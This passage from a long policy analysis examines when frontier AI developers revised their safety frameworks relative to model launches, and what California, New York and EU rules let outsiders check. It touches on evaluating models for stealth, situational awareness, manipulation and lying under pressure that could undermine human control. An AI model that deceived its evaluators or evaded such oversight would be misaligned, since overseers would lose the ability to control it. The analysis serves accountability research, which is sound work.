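Astra's standard safeguards make it refuse dangerous tasks, but GPT-6 Cyber is sold for finding and exploiting flaws, so it can't refuse most such tasks. OpenAI relies more on choosing its customers. Version 2 lists "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard, so OpenAI could release GPT-6 Cyber without revising the text. But this safeguard becomes harder to maintain as OpenAI admits more customers, and the framework again leaves OpenAI to set the limit.

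The release came 79 days after OpenAI announced the rewrite. The previous revision was faster. OpenAI (2025) announced on 7 February 2025 that it was working on a new version and published it 67 days later. This time, more than 100 days had passed since the announcement by the end of November. OpenAI's *Safety* page showed no new Preparedness Framework among its latest entries on 10 November, and the company's 18 November account of its risk management mainly describes new practices.

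In the meantime, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that the company should have to document its case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI revised its Model Spec a month later, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* shows that this document covers how models should behave, not which safeguards a dangerous model needs.

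On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) described a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for industry-wide capability limits. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a limit. Safety frameworks use the same kind of if-then rule, but the proposal leaves enforcement open and does not replace OpenAI's own rules.

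### Does the case count against accommodation?

OpenAI publicly declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and spent time and computing power on new safeguards, rather than rewriting its framework to release the model. It had a good opportunity to rewrite it. Version 2, read literally, called for a halt, but OpenAI had already told readers to expect an update before the Critical level, so a revision in late July would have looked like the fulfilment of an old plan. OpenAI's choice is better evidence of good faith than a revision would have been, and it shows that a framework can delay work at a company under commercial pressure.

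However, OpenAI may not have needed to rewrite anything. If a company's safeguards fall short of a precise requirement, it has to change the requirement, as Anthropic may have done with its footnote on insiders in 2025. A company that only has to "sufficiently minimize" a risk can lower its standard without changing the text, by judging that weaker safeguards are sufficient. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did this for Astra, but the lack of a revision is weaker evidence that OpenAI kept its standard than it would be for a company with precise rules.

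This case is only partly an example of preparation. OpenAI changed its practices before the release and plans to change the framework's text, apparently to cover more of the training process. But the purpose of updating the framework before a model reached Critical was to have the rules ready, and OpenAI instead had to develop its standard while already dealing with a model that needed one.

The case also shows a problem with judging companies by dates alone. If OpenAI had revised the framework in July, critics could have accused it of changing the threshold or the safeguards just before its model reached that level. Because it waited, they can now say it released two Critical models under rules it considered inadequate. Both complaints are reasonable, and a company can avoid them only by revising well before it knows which model will reach the threshold.

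Announcing a rewrite may also weaken the existing framework, because staff who have been told that the rules need to change may take the inconvenient ones less seriously. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated and was rewriting all of it. OpenAI itself said, more mildly, that it planned to "evolve" the framework and build on the current one.

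There is little sign that OpenAI stopped applying version 2. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, OpenAI linked to the April 2025 version and used that version's definition of the threshold. In May, when it published a separate framework for its legal duties, it had called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). But many of the rules that now matter most, such as those on monitoring and network isolation, appear in blog posts instead of the framework, so OpenAI could presumably relax them without following its process for amending the framework.

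The first thing to check in a new version will be whether it keeps the instruction to halt. If OpenAI replaces the instruction with a detailed standard for Critical models, it will have done what it planned in 2025, and outsiders will be able to compare later releases with that standard. If it removes the instruction and relies on "sufficiently minimize" alone, it will have loosened the framework, even if its safeguards are stronger. The timing will also matter more than it did for Astra, because OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. If it publishes the revision shortly before releasing that model, it will need to show that the model improved and that the standards did not just become easier to meet.

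## Do revisions at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow the same timing?

Revisions at these three companies do not follow the same timing. Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework three times, mostly making it stricter, and it published the clearest tightening five months before its next frontier model. Meta had replaced its framework by the day it launched Muse Spark, its first model under a new strategy. xAI launched Grok 4 before it had a final framework.

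| Document | Date | Nearest launches | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 1 day before Gemini 2.0 Pro | Mostly stricter |
| Google, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 57 days before Gemini 3 Pro | Broader, with some thresholds reworded |
| Google, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | About two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, 166 days before Gemini 4 Argon | Stricter |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | 61 days before Llama 4 | First version |
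| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | By 8 April 2026 | In use when Muse Spark launched that day | Unclear |
| xAI, draft | 10 February 2025 | 7 days before Grok 3 | First draft |
| xAI, final version | 20 August 2025 | 42 days after Grok 4 | First version in force |
| xAI, renamed version | 30 December 2025 | 43 days after Grok 4.1 | Towards the wording of California's law |

Google's dates come from the version list on Google DeepMind's website. The 2025 launch dates are the ones commonly given for the companies' announcements.

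### The Paris summit of February 2025

An international summit explains the date of Google's 4 February 2025 revision better than the release of Gemini 2.0 Pro a day later. In Seoul in May 2024, Google, Meta, xAI and other companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the opening, Google revised its own the next day, and xAI dated its draft the day the summit began. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) also linked Google's announcement to the summit.

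These companies had different release schedules, so it's unlikely that model releases led them all to publish within eight days. Google's revision also added methods for dealing with models that might trick people into giving up control. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policies, also mentions deployment procedures for misuse risks.

### Google's early warnings

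Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could help cause severe harm without added safeguards. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, because a model can improve between rounds of tests.

Under the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. Suppose the critical level is 100 and models gain 15 points between tests. The alert threshold should then be about 85, because a model that scores 88, for example, could pass 100 before the next test. If models start gaining 25 points between tests, the threshold has to drop to 75.

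Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, no longer sets fixed intervals for testing. Google now tests each new frontier model, except small, low-risk ones, before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment if a later version has improved enough to undermine the original safety argument. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response, usually more safeguards.

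Google can also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. The framework doesn't give the test scores that trigger an alert, so Google can change them without revising the framework. A search for revisions would miss such a change, even one made the day before a launch.

Several Gemini models have reached an alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the threshold for cyberattacks, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a record of the model's card. Google had reported the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. It also reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons.

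### Did Google then change the cyber rule?

Google changed the cyber rule twice after its models began to reach the alert threshold. Version 2.0 had set the critical level at significant help that cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks at least tenfold. In version 3.0, published several months after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold, Google changed the critical level to enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

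The new wording leaves more room for judgement. If a model cuts the cost of an attack from $1 million to $100,000, it meets the old test. To apply the new one, Google also has to estimate how many more attacks would follow and how much damage they would do. Google explains in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

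This revision is the best candidate for accommodation among Google's revisions, because it reworded a threshold that the company's models were already approaching. But Google had little to gain, because at that level it would have had to write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and meet the second of RAND's five security levels, which a company of its size had probably already reached. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also triggered the cyber alert under the new wording, so the change didn't stop the warnings.

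Version 3.0 also added a critical level for harmful manipulation, and the report for the next model, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), lists manipulation among the risk domains it covers. The revision extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

The second change to the cyber rule tightened it. In April 2026, about two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, Google raised the recommended security for its cyber, CBRN and manipulation levels to what it calls Security Level 2+. This adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for example through dedicated insider risk teams and mock attacks by experts. The change log lists no change to the definition of the cyber level. Anthropic, by contrast, had loosened its requirements for protection against insiders in May 2025, just before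 Opus 4 came out.

The tightening was probably smaller than it looks. Google gives background checks as an example of the new measures, but elsewhere in the document it lists them among its existing baseline controls. Security Level 2+ is also only a recommendation. Google can release a model with weaker security if it judges that security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models.

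*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the higher standard but criticises the framework for relying on Google's own judgement with little outside accountability. The new governance section doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. This criticism is more serious than any about the date, because a stricter threshold has little effect if nobody has clear authority to enforce it.

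Version 3.1 tightened the framework, but the same post points out that it was the only version Google published without a press release. Google did list the changes in the document and added a short note to its announcement of version 3.0.

### Gemini 4 Argon under the April rules

Google didn't revise its framework in the months before it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) found that version 3.1 was still the newest a week before the announcement. Google first gave the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

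Google may not have planned the long gap between revision and launch, so the gap could make the revision look more independent of the release schedule than it was. Blaze Media's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026) reports that Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and missed the deadline. If the model had come out on time, version 3.1 of the framework would have preceded the next Pro launch by about two months. Google also released lighter Flash models in the meantime, and counting them as major launches would shorten the gap further.

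Google's April additions are better evidence than the number of days. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less than severe harm. One of them applies to models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Version 3.0 had only an exploratory approach to this danger, with no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Under version 3.1, Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing such a model or using it internally for high-risk work.

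*Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the model's safety report, quotes Google's conclusion that it could not rule out the model "approaching" the new stealth level and the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is weaker than OpenAI's statement about Astra, because a model can approach a threshold without reaching it. Still, Google had added a rule in April that made its next frontier model harder to clear, and it kept the rule when the model arrived, which is the opposite of what accommodation predicts.

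But Google may not have needed to change the text. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider how few people will get the model and whether rival models with similar abilities have weaker safeguards. It can also skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if it considers the risk acceptable. A company with this much discretion can usually approve a model under its existing rules, much as OpenAI could under the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

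Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the whole industry, complaining that "no one is willing to commit to anything". He thinks overall judgements based on many tests work if a company has a strong safety culture but fail completely if it only wants to appear safe. He considers the major developers' decisions reasonable so far.

### Meta's switch to a closed model

Meta's February 2025 framework had an unusually clear rule for stopping a release. It rated a model's risk "high" if the model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophic attacks Meta had described. Meta would not release such a model, and would limit access to a small research team, until safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate". If a model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it.

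The stricter rule's main weakness was the word "uniquely". If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, each company could argue that its model was not uniquely responsible. The rule would therefore be weakest when several developers reached a dangerous ability at about the same time, which is fairly likely in a competitive industry.

Meta had a new framework by the time it launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. In its launch post, Meta states that it assessed the model under the "updated Advanced AI Scaling Framework", which defines threat models, tests and deployment thresholds, and that it tested the model before and after adding safeguards. The post is too brief to show whether the rule for stopping a release became stricter or looser, or whether Meta would still hold back a model with "high" risk.

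Muse Spark also ended Meta's usual practice of publishing the weights of its leading models. *Life After Llama* describes the change as a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built products on Meta's open Llama models. The change also matters for Meta's safety framework, because anyone who downloads open weights can remove the safeguards, and Meta can't recall the copies. If Meta keeps the weights, it can monitor users, block accounts and fix a jailbreak after release, so a framework for closed models can reasonably allow some releases that would be reckless with open weights.

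So Meta had a reason to rewrite its framework even if Muse Spark was no more dangerous than Llama 4. Changes to how Meta builds models may also have contributed to the rewrite. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta had rebuilt its AI development methods over nine months and called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which each generation validates the approach before the company trains a larger one. The new framework's name fits this plan. The new strategy was probably a shared cause of the model and the framework.

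Meta may still have revised its framework to accommodate Muse Spark, because the two changes may have had different effects. Closed weights would justify relying more on monitoring, for example, but not raising the level of dangerous ability that Meta was willing to release. Checking whether Meta did this would require applying the February 2025 rule to Muse Spark's test results with its safeguards on. The old rule would have blocked the model's release if it rated "high", but Meta didn't need a new framework to release it if it rated "moderate".

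### xAI launched first and wrote the rule later

xAI (2025) dated its first draft 10 February and limited it to future models "not currently in development". Grok 3 came out a week later, so the draft didn't apply to it. The company promised an updated version within three months.

xAI then issued a copy dated 20 February, three days after Grok 3, with the same limit and the same promise. The later date could be read as moving the deadline from 10 May to 20 May, but xAI missed both. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, credits the watchdog group The Midas Project with pointing out that the first deadline had passed.

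In March 2025, METR (2025) included xAI's policy among twelve published frontier safety policies, though it labelled the policy as a draft. A count of companies with policies would therefore have included xAI, even though its draft applied to no model that existed or was being built when xAI wrote it.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and Fortune (2025) reported eight days later that the company had published no safety report for it. xAI's draft framework may not have covered Grok 4, depending on whether the company had begun developing the model by February. xAI published the final framework on 20 August, 102 days after the original deadline.

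xAI's final policy was more precise than Google's in promising numerical thresholds for both malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the policy does very little to reduce risk. In the comments, one participant argues that a tendency to lie under pressure has almost nothing to do with the danger of a misaligned model.

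Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, citing company documents and AI Lab Watch, that xAI soon broke its new policy with Grok Code Fast 1, released on 28 August, eight days after the policy. xAI didn't loosen the policy to clear the model. If a company releases a model that fails its rules without revising them, a list of its revisions would not show the violation.

xAI's December 2025 revision is the clearest example here of a revision tied to a legal deadline. xAI updated the document on 30 December, two days before California's law took effect, and the deadline is enough to explain the date without a Grok launch. xAI states near the top of the document that it complies with the law. It also changed the title from "Risk Management Framework" to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is close to the law's term, and added "catastrophic risks" to the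 opening description.

### Why a late rule can matter as much

If a company weakens a requirement eight days before a launch, outsiders can at least compare the old text with the new one. Greenblatt did this the day after Opus 4 came out, asking whether Anthropic's security had met the earlier wording. Nobody could ask the same about Grok 4, because xAI had no final requirement at the time.

A company that writes its rules after a launch can also choose limits that its current model already meets. For example, if a model lies in 40% of tests, a company that already knows this can set the limit at 50% and report a pass, when it might have chosen 30% before testing. xAI published its final policy at about the same time as its first model card, so it could have known its results when it set its limits. This doesn't prove that xAI fitted the limits to the results, but it makes a pass less informative.

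The delay also left the public exposed, because people could use Grok 4 for 42 days without any final standard for its safeguards. Little harm could follow if the model was far from dangerous, and xAI may have tested it privately. But outsiders could not check either possibility, and the same would have been true of a much more dangerous model.

xAI could argue that a rule based on experience with a real model is better than one written in advance. This is the usual argument for preparation, and it is a good reason to revise a framework after a launch. It is a poor reason to have no framework at the launch, since xAI could have adopted its draft in May and improved it in August.

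Other developers have published safety evidence late, even if their frameworks were on time. Gemini 2.5 Pro became available on 25 March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Google still hadn't published the model card by 9 April, apparently breaking promises to governments. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the magazine that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market first and look into its safety later. Google already had a framework in force, but readers couldn't see how the model had performed under it.

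The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* dates a separate safety report on Muse Spark to 3 June 2026, 56 days after launch. If that date is right, Meta's new framework was in use on launch day, but the detailed evidence about the first model it covered came much later.

A search for revisions in the two weeks before a launch would miss most of these cases. It would not link the August policy to Grok 4, because the policy came six weeks after the launch, and it would leave out late model cards because they aren't revisions. To find these cases, an analyst has to check which rules and test results were public on the day of each launch.

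### Does closeness to a launch go with loosening?

Revisions made close to a launch don't consistently loosen or tighten a framework. Google made its framework mostly stricter one day before Gemini 2.0 Pro. Anthropic loosened its rules 52 days before Opus 4 and again eight days before. OpenAI's revision the day before o3 loosened some rules and tightened others. Meta also replaced its framework close to a launch, but it is unclear whether the new one is looser or stricter.

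Whether a developer loosens a rule may depend more on how precise the rule is. The rules on insiders and novel weapons that Anthropic changed were both fairly specific. Google's main conditions for release depend on whether it finds the remaining risk acceptable, so it could add new thresholds with little danger of blocking its own models. xAI also had a precise limit, but it released a model that exceeded it.

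There are too few cases to confirm this pattern, and Google's rewording of the cyber level shows that a company may also make a precise rule vaguer well before the rule applies. But if the pattern holds, counting loosenings is an unfair way to compare developers, because a company that makes specific promises has more to loosen than one that promises only to use its judgement and can keep the same text through every launch.

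## What do change logs, notice rules and laws let outsiders check?

Outsiders can usually check what a developer changed in its framework and when the change took effect, but rarely when the developer decided on it, which model it was testing at the time, or whether its safeguards met the previous version. California's law, and New York's from January 2027, require developers to justify a material change within 30 days, so the justification may come well after a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to meet their legal duties, so a change to their better-known frameworks may not trigger these laws.

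### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes the most about its revisions. It lists every version of its policy with an effective date and a short explanation, and includes a longer change log in the policy itself. After the May 2026 revision, the list linked redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline for 3.0 would be of little use because Anthropic rewrote nearly everything, but one for 2.1 would help more because that revision withdrew the promise about ASL-4. Garrison Lovely mentioned a redline that covered this promise, so Anthropic may have posted one elsewhere.

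Redlines can reveal what a change log leaves out, such as the narrower scope of Risk Reports in version 3.1.

Anthropic's promise of notice has weakened over time. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic promised to publish any update before implementing it. The only substantial loosening that policy described was a response to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would present its case publicly as far as possible. The October 2024 version kept the promise to publish first but dropped the condition about consulting governments. Neither version set a minimum notice period, so Anthropic could have posted a new text an hour before implementing it. Since July 2026, Anthropic can post a new text on the day it takes effect.

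In its list of changes for version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI did not mention that it had dropped its promise of independent audits, and it played down the change in testing that Steven Adler objected to. Google lists its changes in the framework document itself, while Meta's launch post was too short to show what had changed in its framework.

None of these companies routinely publishes the three facts that would help outsiders most: when it approved a revision, how a model's safeguards compare with the previous text, and which model it was testing when it made the revision. Anthropic, for example, logs each revision's effective date but not the date its board approved it. System cards describe a model's safeguards only under the current text. Outsiders can sometimes work out later which model the company was testing, as they could from the Mythos Preview system card, but Anthropic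 didn't publish that card to explain the revision.

### California: 30 days to explain

Suppose a developer loosens a clause of its framework on Monday 1 February 2027 because its new model's safeguards would not meet the old wording, then launches the model on Tuesday. The company does business in California, New York and the European Union, and the clause is in the document it uses to comply with the rules in all three.

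California's SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

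The company in the example therefore has until 3 March, 29 days after the launch, to publish the new clause and its reasons. It doesn't have to publish the old text alongside the new, mark the changes, or give the date of the decision. It also has to decide whether the change is material, a term the law doesn't define. Anthropic called its 2025 change to the footnote on insiders "a minor revision", and a company that saw its Monday edit the same way might conclude that it didn't have to give a justification.

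By Tuesday, the company must also publish a transparency report on the model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. If "its framework" means the new version, the company can truthfully report that it complied. Readers may not learn for another month that the company had changed the framework the day before.

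Until the company publishes the new version, the public framework still contains the stricter clause. California's attorney general could argue that the company must follow the published text and that launching under an unpublished one violates the law. The company could answer that the law expressly gives it 30 days to publish the change. The law's wording somewhat favors the company, but a cautious developer would publish before launching.

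Two other parts of the law give outsiders slightly more protection. The company may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If it reported full compliance without mentioning Monday's change, it might violate this rule. Loosening a clause also doesn't excuse earlier violations. If staff were already using the model in January, the old clause applied to it then, and the safeguards fell short, the company broke its framework at that time.

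The attorney general would still have to find out about a violation. The law protects employees who report one if their job is to assess or manage the relevant risks, and these employees are the most likely to know the state of the safeguards. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Officials may therefore learn about a model before its launch, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

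Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the full rules cover. The law may mainly affect what companies are willing to admit publicly.

The law doesn't stop developers from loosening their safety frameworks. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier, similar draft noted that the bill set no specific standards for developers' safety plans and only required developers to explain how they handled the risks. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's claim that, under the law, transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That claim only rules out dropping them without notice, and a company can still say nothing about a change for 30 days.

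### Europe: the regulator learns more than the public

The EU Code of Practice is stricter about documenting changes, but it is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European Commission could begin enforcing the relevant rules on 2 August 2026. Signatories may withdraw from the code at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

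The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's rules on frameworks. Every update, material or not, must include a change log that describes how and why the company changed the framework, with a version number and date. The company must also give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it. If the company in the example confirmed the change on Monday, 1 February, it would have until Monday, 8 February.

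The code may also contain something close to a notice rule. A company must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. If this deadline also applies to updates, the company could not rely on Monday's change for Tuesday's launch, because it would have needed to confirm the new text by 19 January. The more natural reading seems to be that the deadline applies only to the first framework, since it appears in the section on creating a framework and the separate section on updates doesn't repeat it. But the code asks companies to interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which gives the AI Office some basis for applying the deadline to updates too.

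Two less prominent requirements could help the AI Office judge the company's motives:

- The framework must estimate when the company expects to have a model above the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached. If the company had forecast in December that it would reach the next tier by February, the Office would know that it loosened the clause just when it expected to need it.
- The company must assess its framework at least every 12 months after a model reaches the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is becoming inadequate or that it isn't following it. The assessment must record any failures to follow the framework since the last one, and the reasons. This is the closest any of these rules come to asking whether the safeguards met the old text.

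The second requirement is weak in practice because the rule on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but doesn't mention the assessment. The Office can request information, but its staff must know what to ask for. The experts who led the chapter's drafting wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, partly because they expected compliance to depend on people with the technical skill to judge it.

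The public may see much less than regulators. OpenAI, for instance, gives the AI Office one framework and publishes a summary of it, so the office could know about a change that the public cannot check.

### New York: mostly the same rule

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's 30-day rule almost word for word, so it will add little to the timetable when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, the same as California's, but it rises to $3 million for later ones.

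| After a loosening on Monday 1 February and a launch on Tuesday | California | EU code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the new text? | The public | The AI Office | The public |
| By when? | 3 March | 8 February | 3 March |
| Must the company give reasons? | Yes, if the change is material | Yes, for any change | Yes, if the change is material |
| Must it publish a report on the model by launch? | Yes | It must report to the AI Office | Yes |
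| Must it give notice before the change? | No | Possibly two weeks before launch | No |
| Must it show whether its safeguards met the old text? | No | Only in its own assessment | No |

The original version of New York's law would have required developers to disclose more. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 removed a requirement that developers undergo a yearly independent compliance audit and publish a redacted version of the report. The amendments also removed whistleblower protections and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that developers would no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model.

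The new version has one advantage over California's. Cooley notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional publication requirements. The office could perhaps require developers to publish a redline or the date of a decision without a new law. However, the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, which could affect both states' laws.

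### Two documents at each company

The example assumed that the company loosened the document it uses to comply with the law. At OpenAI this would be the Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, not the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI names the newer document as its framework under California's law and promises to publish justifications for material updates to it within 30 days. It makes no such promise there about the Preparedness Framework. California's law had been in force for almost five months when OpenAI published the new framework, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement which document it had used to comply since January.

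The two documents overlap, which limits the gap. The highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework has nearly the same definition as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, and in both documents OpenAI promises not to release a dangerous model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If OpenAI loosened the definition or the promise in only one document, readers could point out the difference.

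OpenAI's instruction to halt development of a Critical model appears only in its Preparedness Framework. The company could delete it without changing the newer Frontier Governance Framework, and could then argue that it did not have to justify the deletion to anyone. The Frontier Governance Framework also mostly covers models OpenAI has released and includes internal use only in some cases, whereas many of the Preparedness Framework's rules apply during development.

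Anthropic had already made the same split with its Frontier Compliance Framework, announced on 19 December in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). All five of Anthropic's 2026 revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy came after the law took effect, but the law would require Anthropic to justify them only if the policy also counts as a framework under the law, or if Anthropic made matching changes to the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic explained the revisions publicly anyway. Future management could disclose less, and it is unclear whether the law would prevent that.

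xAI seems to have gone the other way by renaming its existing policy to match the law, so changes to that policy probably do trigger the duty.

A company probably also cannot escape the law just by choosing which document to label as its framework. California defines a frontier AI framework as any documented set of technical and organisational protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy both fit that definition. OpenAI describes its two documents as together setting out its practices. But the law requires each developer to publish "a" framework, which suggests that one is enough. The ban on misleading statements is clearer, because it covers everything a developer claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, including claims about a voluntary policy.

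I think OpenAI's decision to have two documents is defensible. It wants the Preparedness Framework to go beyond what the law requires and to use its own definitions of risk, and if every ambitious promise could lead to a fine, lawyers would advise making fewer of them. But the split also means that a company can drop its stricter promises with less legal risk than its other ones.

### Who keeps the old text?

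Outsiders need the old version of a framework to check a developer's account of a change. None of the three sets of rules clearly requires the company to keep that version online, so outsiders depend on archives and on people who compare the copies, as Zhu did.

Archives have gaps too. AGORA warns that its plain-text copies may omit footnotes and tables. A tracker that compared only the main text would have missed Anthropic's footnote change of May 2025, so trackers need to save the original files, not just the text.

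### Rules that would make timing more informative

The easiest improvement would be for developers to publish the date they approved each change and name the most capable model they were testing that day. A company that objected to revealing an unannounced model could give the name to a regulator or wait until launch to publish it. The two-day reporting rule for stock options worked partly because it left executives little time to choose a date in hindsight, and 30 days leaves a developer much more time.

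A second improvement would be a fixed notice period. The EU code's two-week deadline comes closest to this, if it covers updates. The original RAISE Act's requirement to publish a plan before release was weaker. A 30-day period would often have mattered, because seven of the nine revisions (eight by Anthropic and one by OpenAI) took effect within 30 days before a major launch. One of the seven was Anthropic's version 3.2, which only added oversight, so a rule that delayed every change would also delay improvements.

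Delaying only the changes that loosen a framework would require someone to decide which changes do so, which is often difficult. A simpler rule is that a model must meet both the old and the new text until the notice period ends. Stricter clauses would then apply immediately, and looser ones only after the period ends.

The main drawback of a 30-day rule is that a company could not quickly fix a known error that makes its framework too strict. Suppose a framework requires a model to fail a certain test before release, and staff discover that a scoring mistake makes every model pass. A harmless model might then wait a month for release. An exception for emergencies would help, but companies would be tempted to use it whenever a launch was close. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter faced a similar problem with the code itself, and recommended updating it on a regular schedule, such as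 every two years, and allowing changes with immediate effect only in "very rare and exceptional cases".

A stricter option would be to judge each model by the text in force when its testing began. Anthropic had presumably started testing Mythos 5 before it reworded the threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, so it would have had to apply the old wording. It could still have argued for its narrower interpretation, but readers could have compared that argument with the old wording. This rule might have affected Mythos Preview much more, because Anthropic probably began testing it under the stricter policy that version 3.0 replaced. Anyone who thinks that policy was unworkable will see this as a good reason to reject the rule.

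A freeze also needs a clear starting point, because developers test models throughout training and could claim that a late version was a new model. A milder rule would let the company apply its revised framework but require it to report how the model and its safeguards fared under the old one. The company could then fix errors in the framework immediately, and outsiders would still get the most useful evidence about its motives.

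Outsiders would have to trust the company's report unless somebody else checked it. Zach Stein-Perlman called for strong third-party auditing in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, and New York's abandoned audit requirement would have made such checks annual. For revisions, it would be more useful for an auditor to check, before a change takes effect, whether the company meets the clause it wants to change. That is a much smaller job than auditing a whole framework, though the auditor would need access to sensitive security information and might delay an urgent fix.

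Audits also work only if the clause is precise enough to check. An auditor could count the employees with access to a model's weights, but could hardly certify that a company had mitigated "most insider risk" or "sufficiently minimized" a danger. If notice and audit rules applied only to precise promises, developers would have another reason to write vague ones, or to move the precise ones into blog posts they can change at any time.
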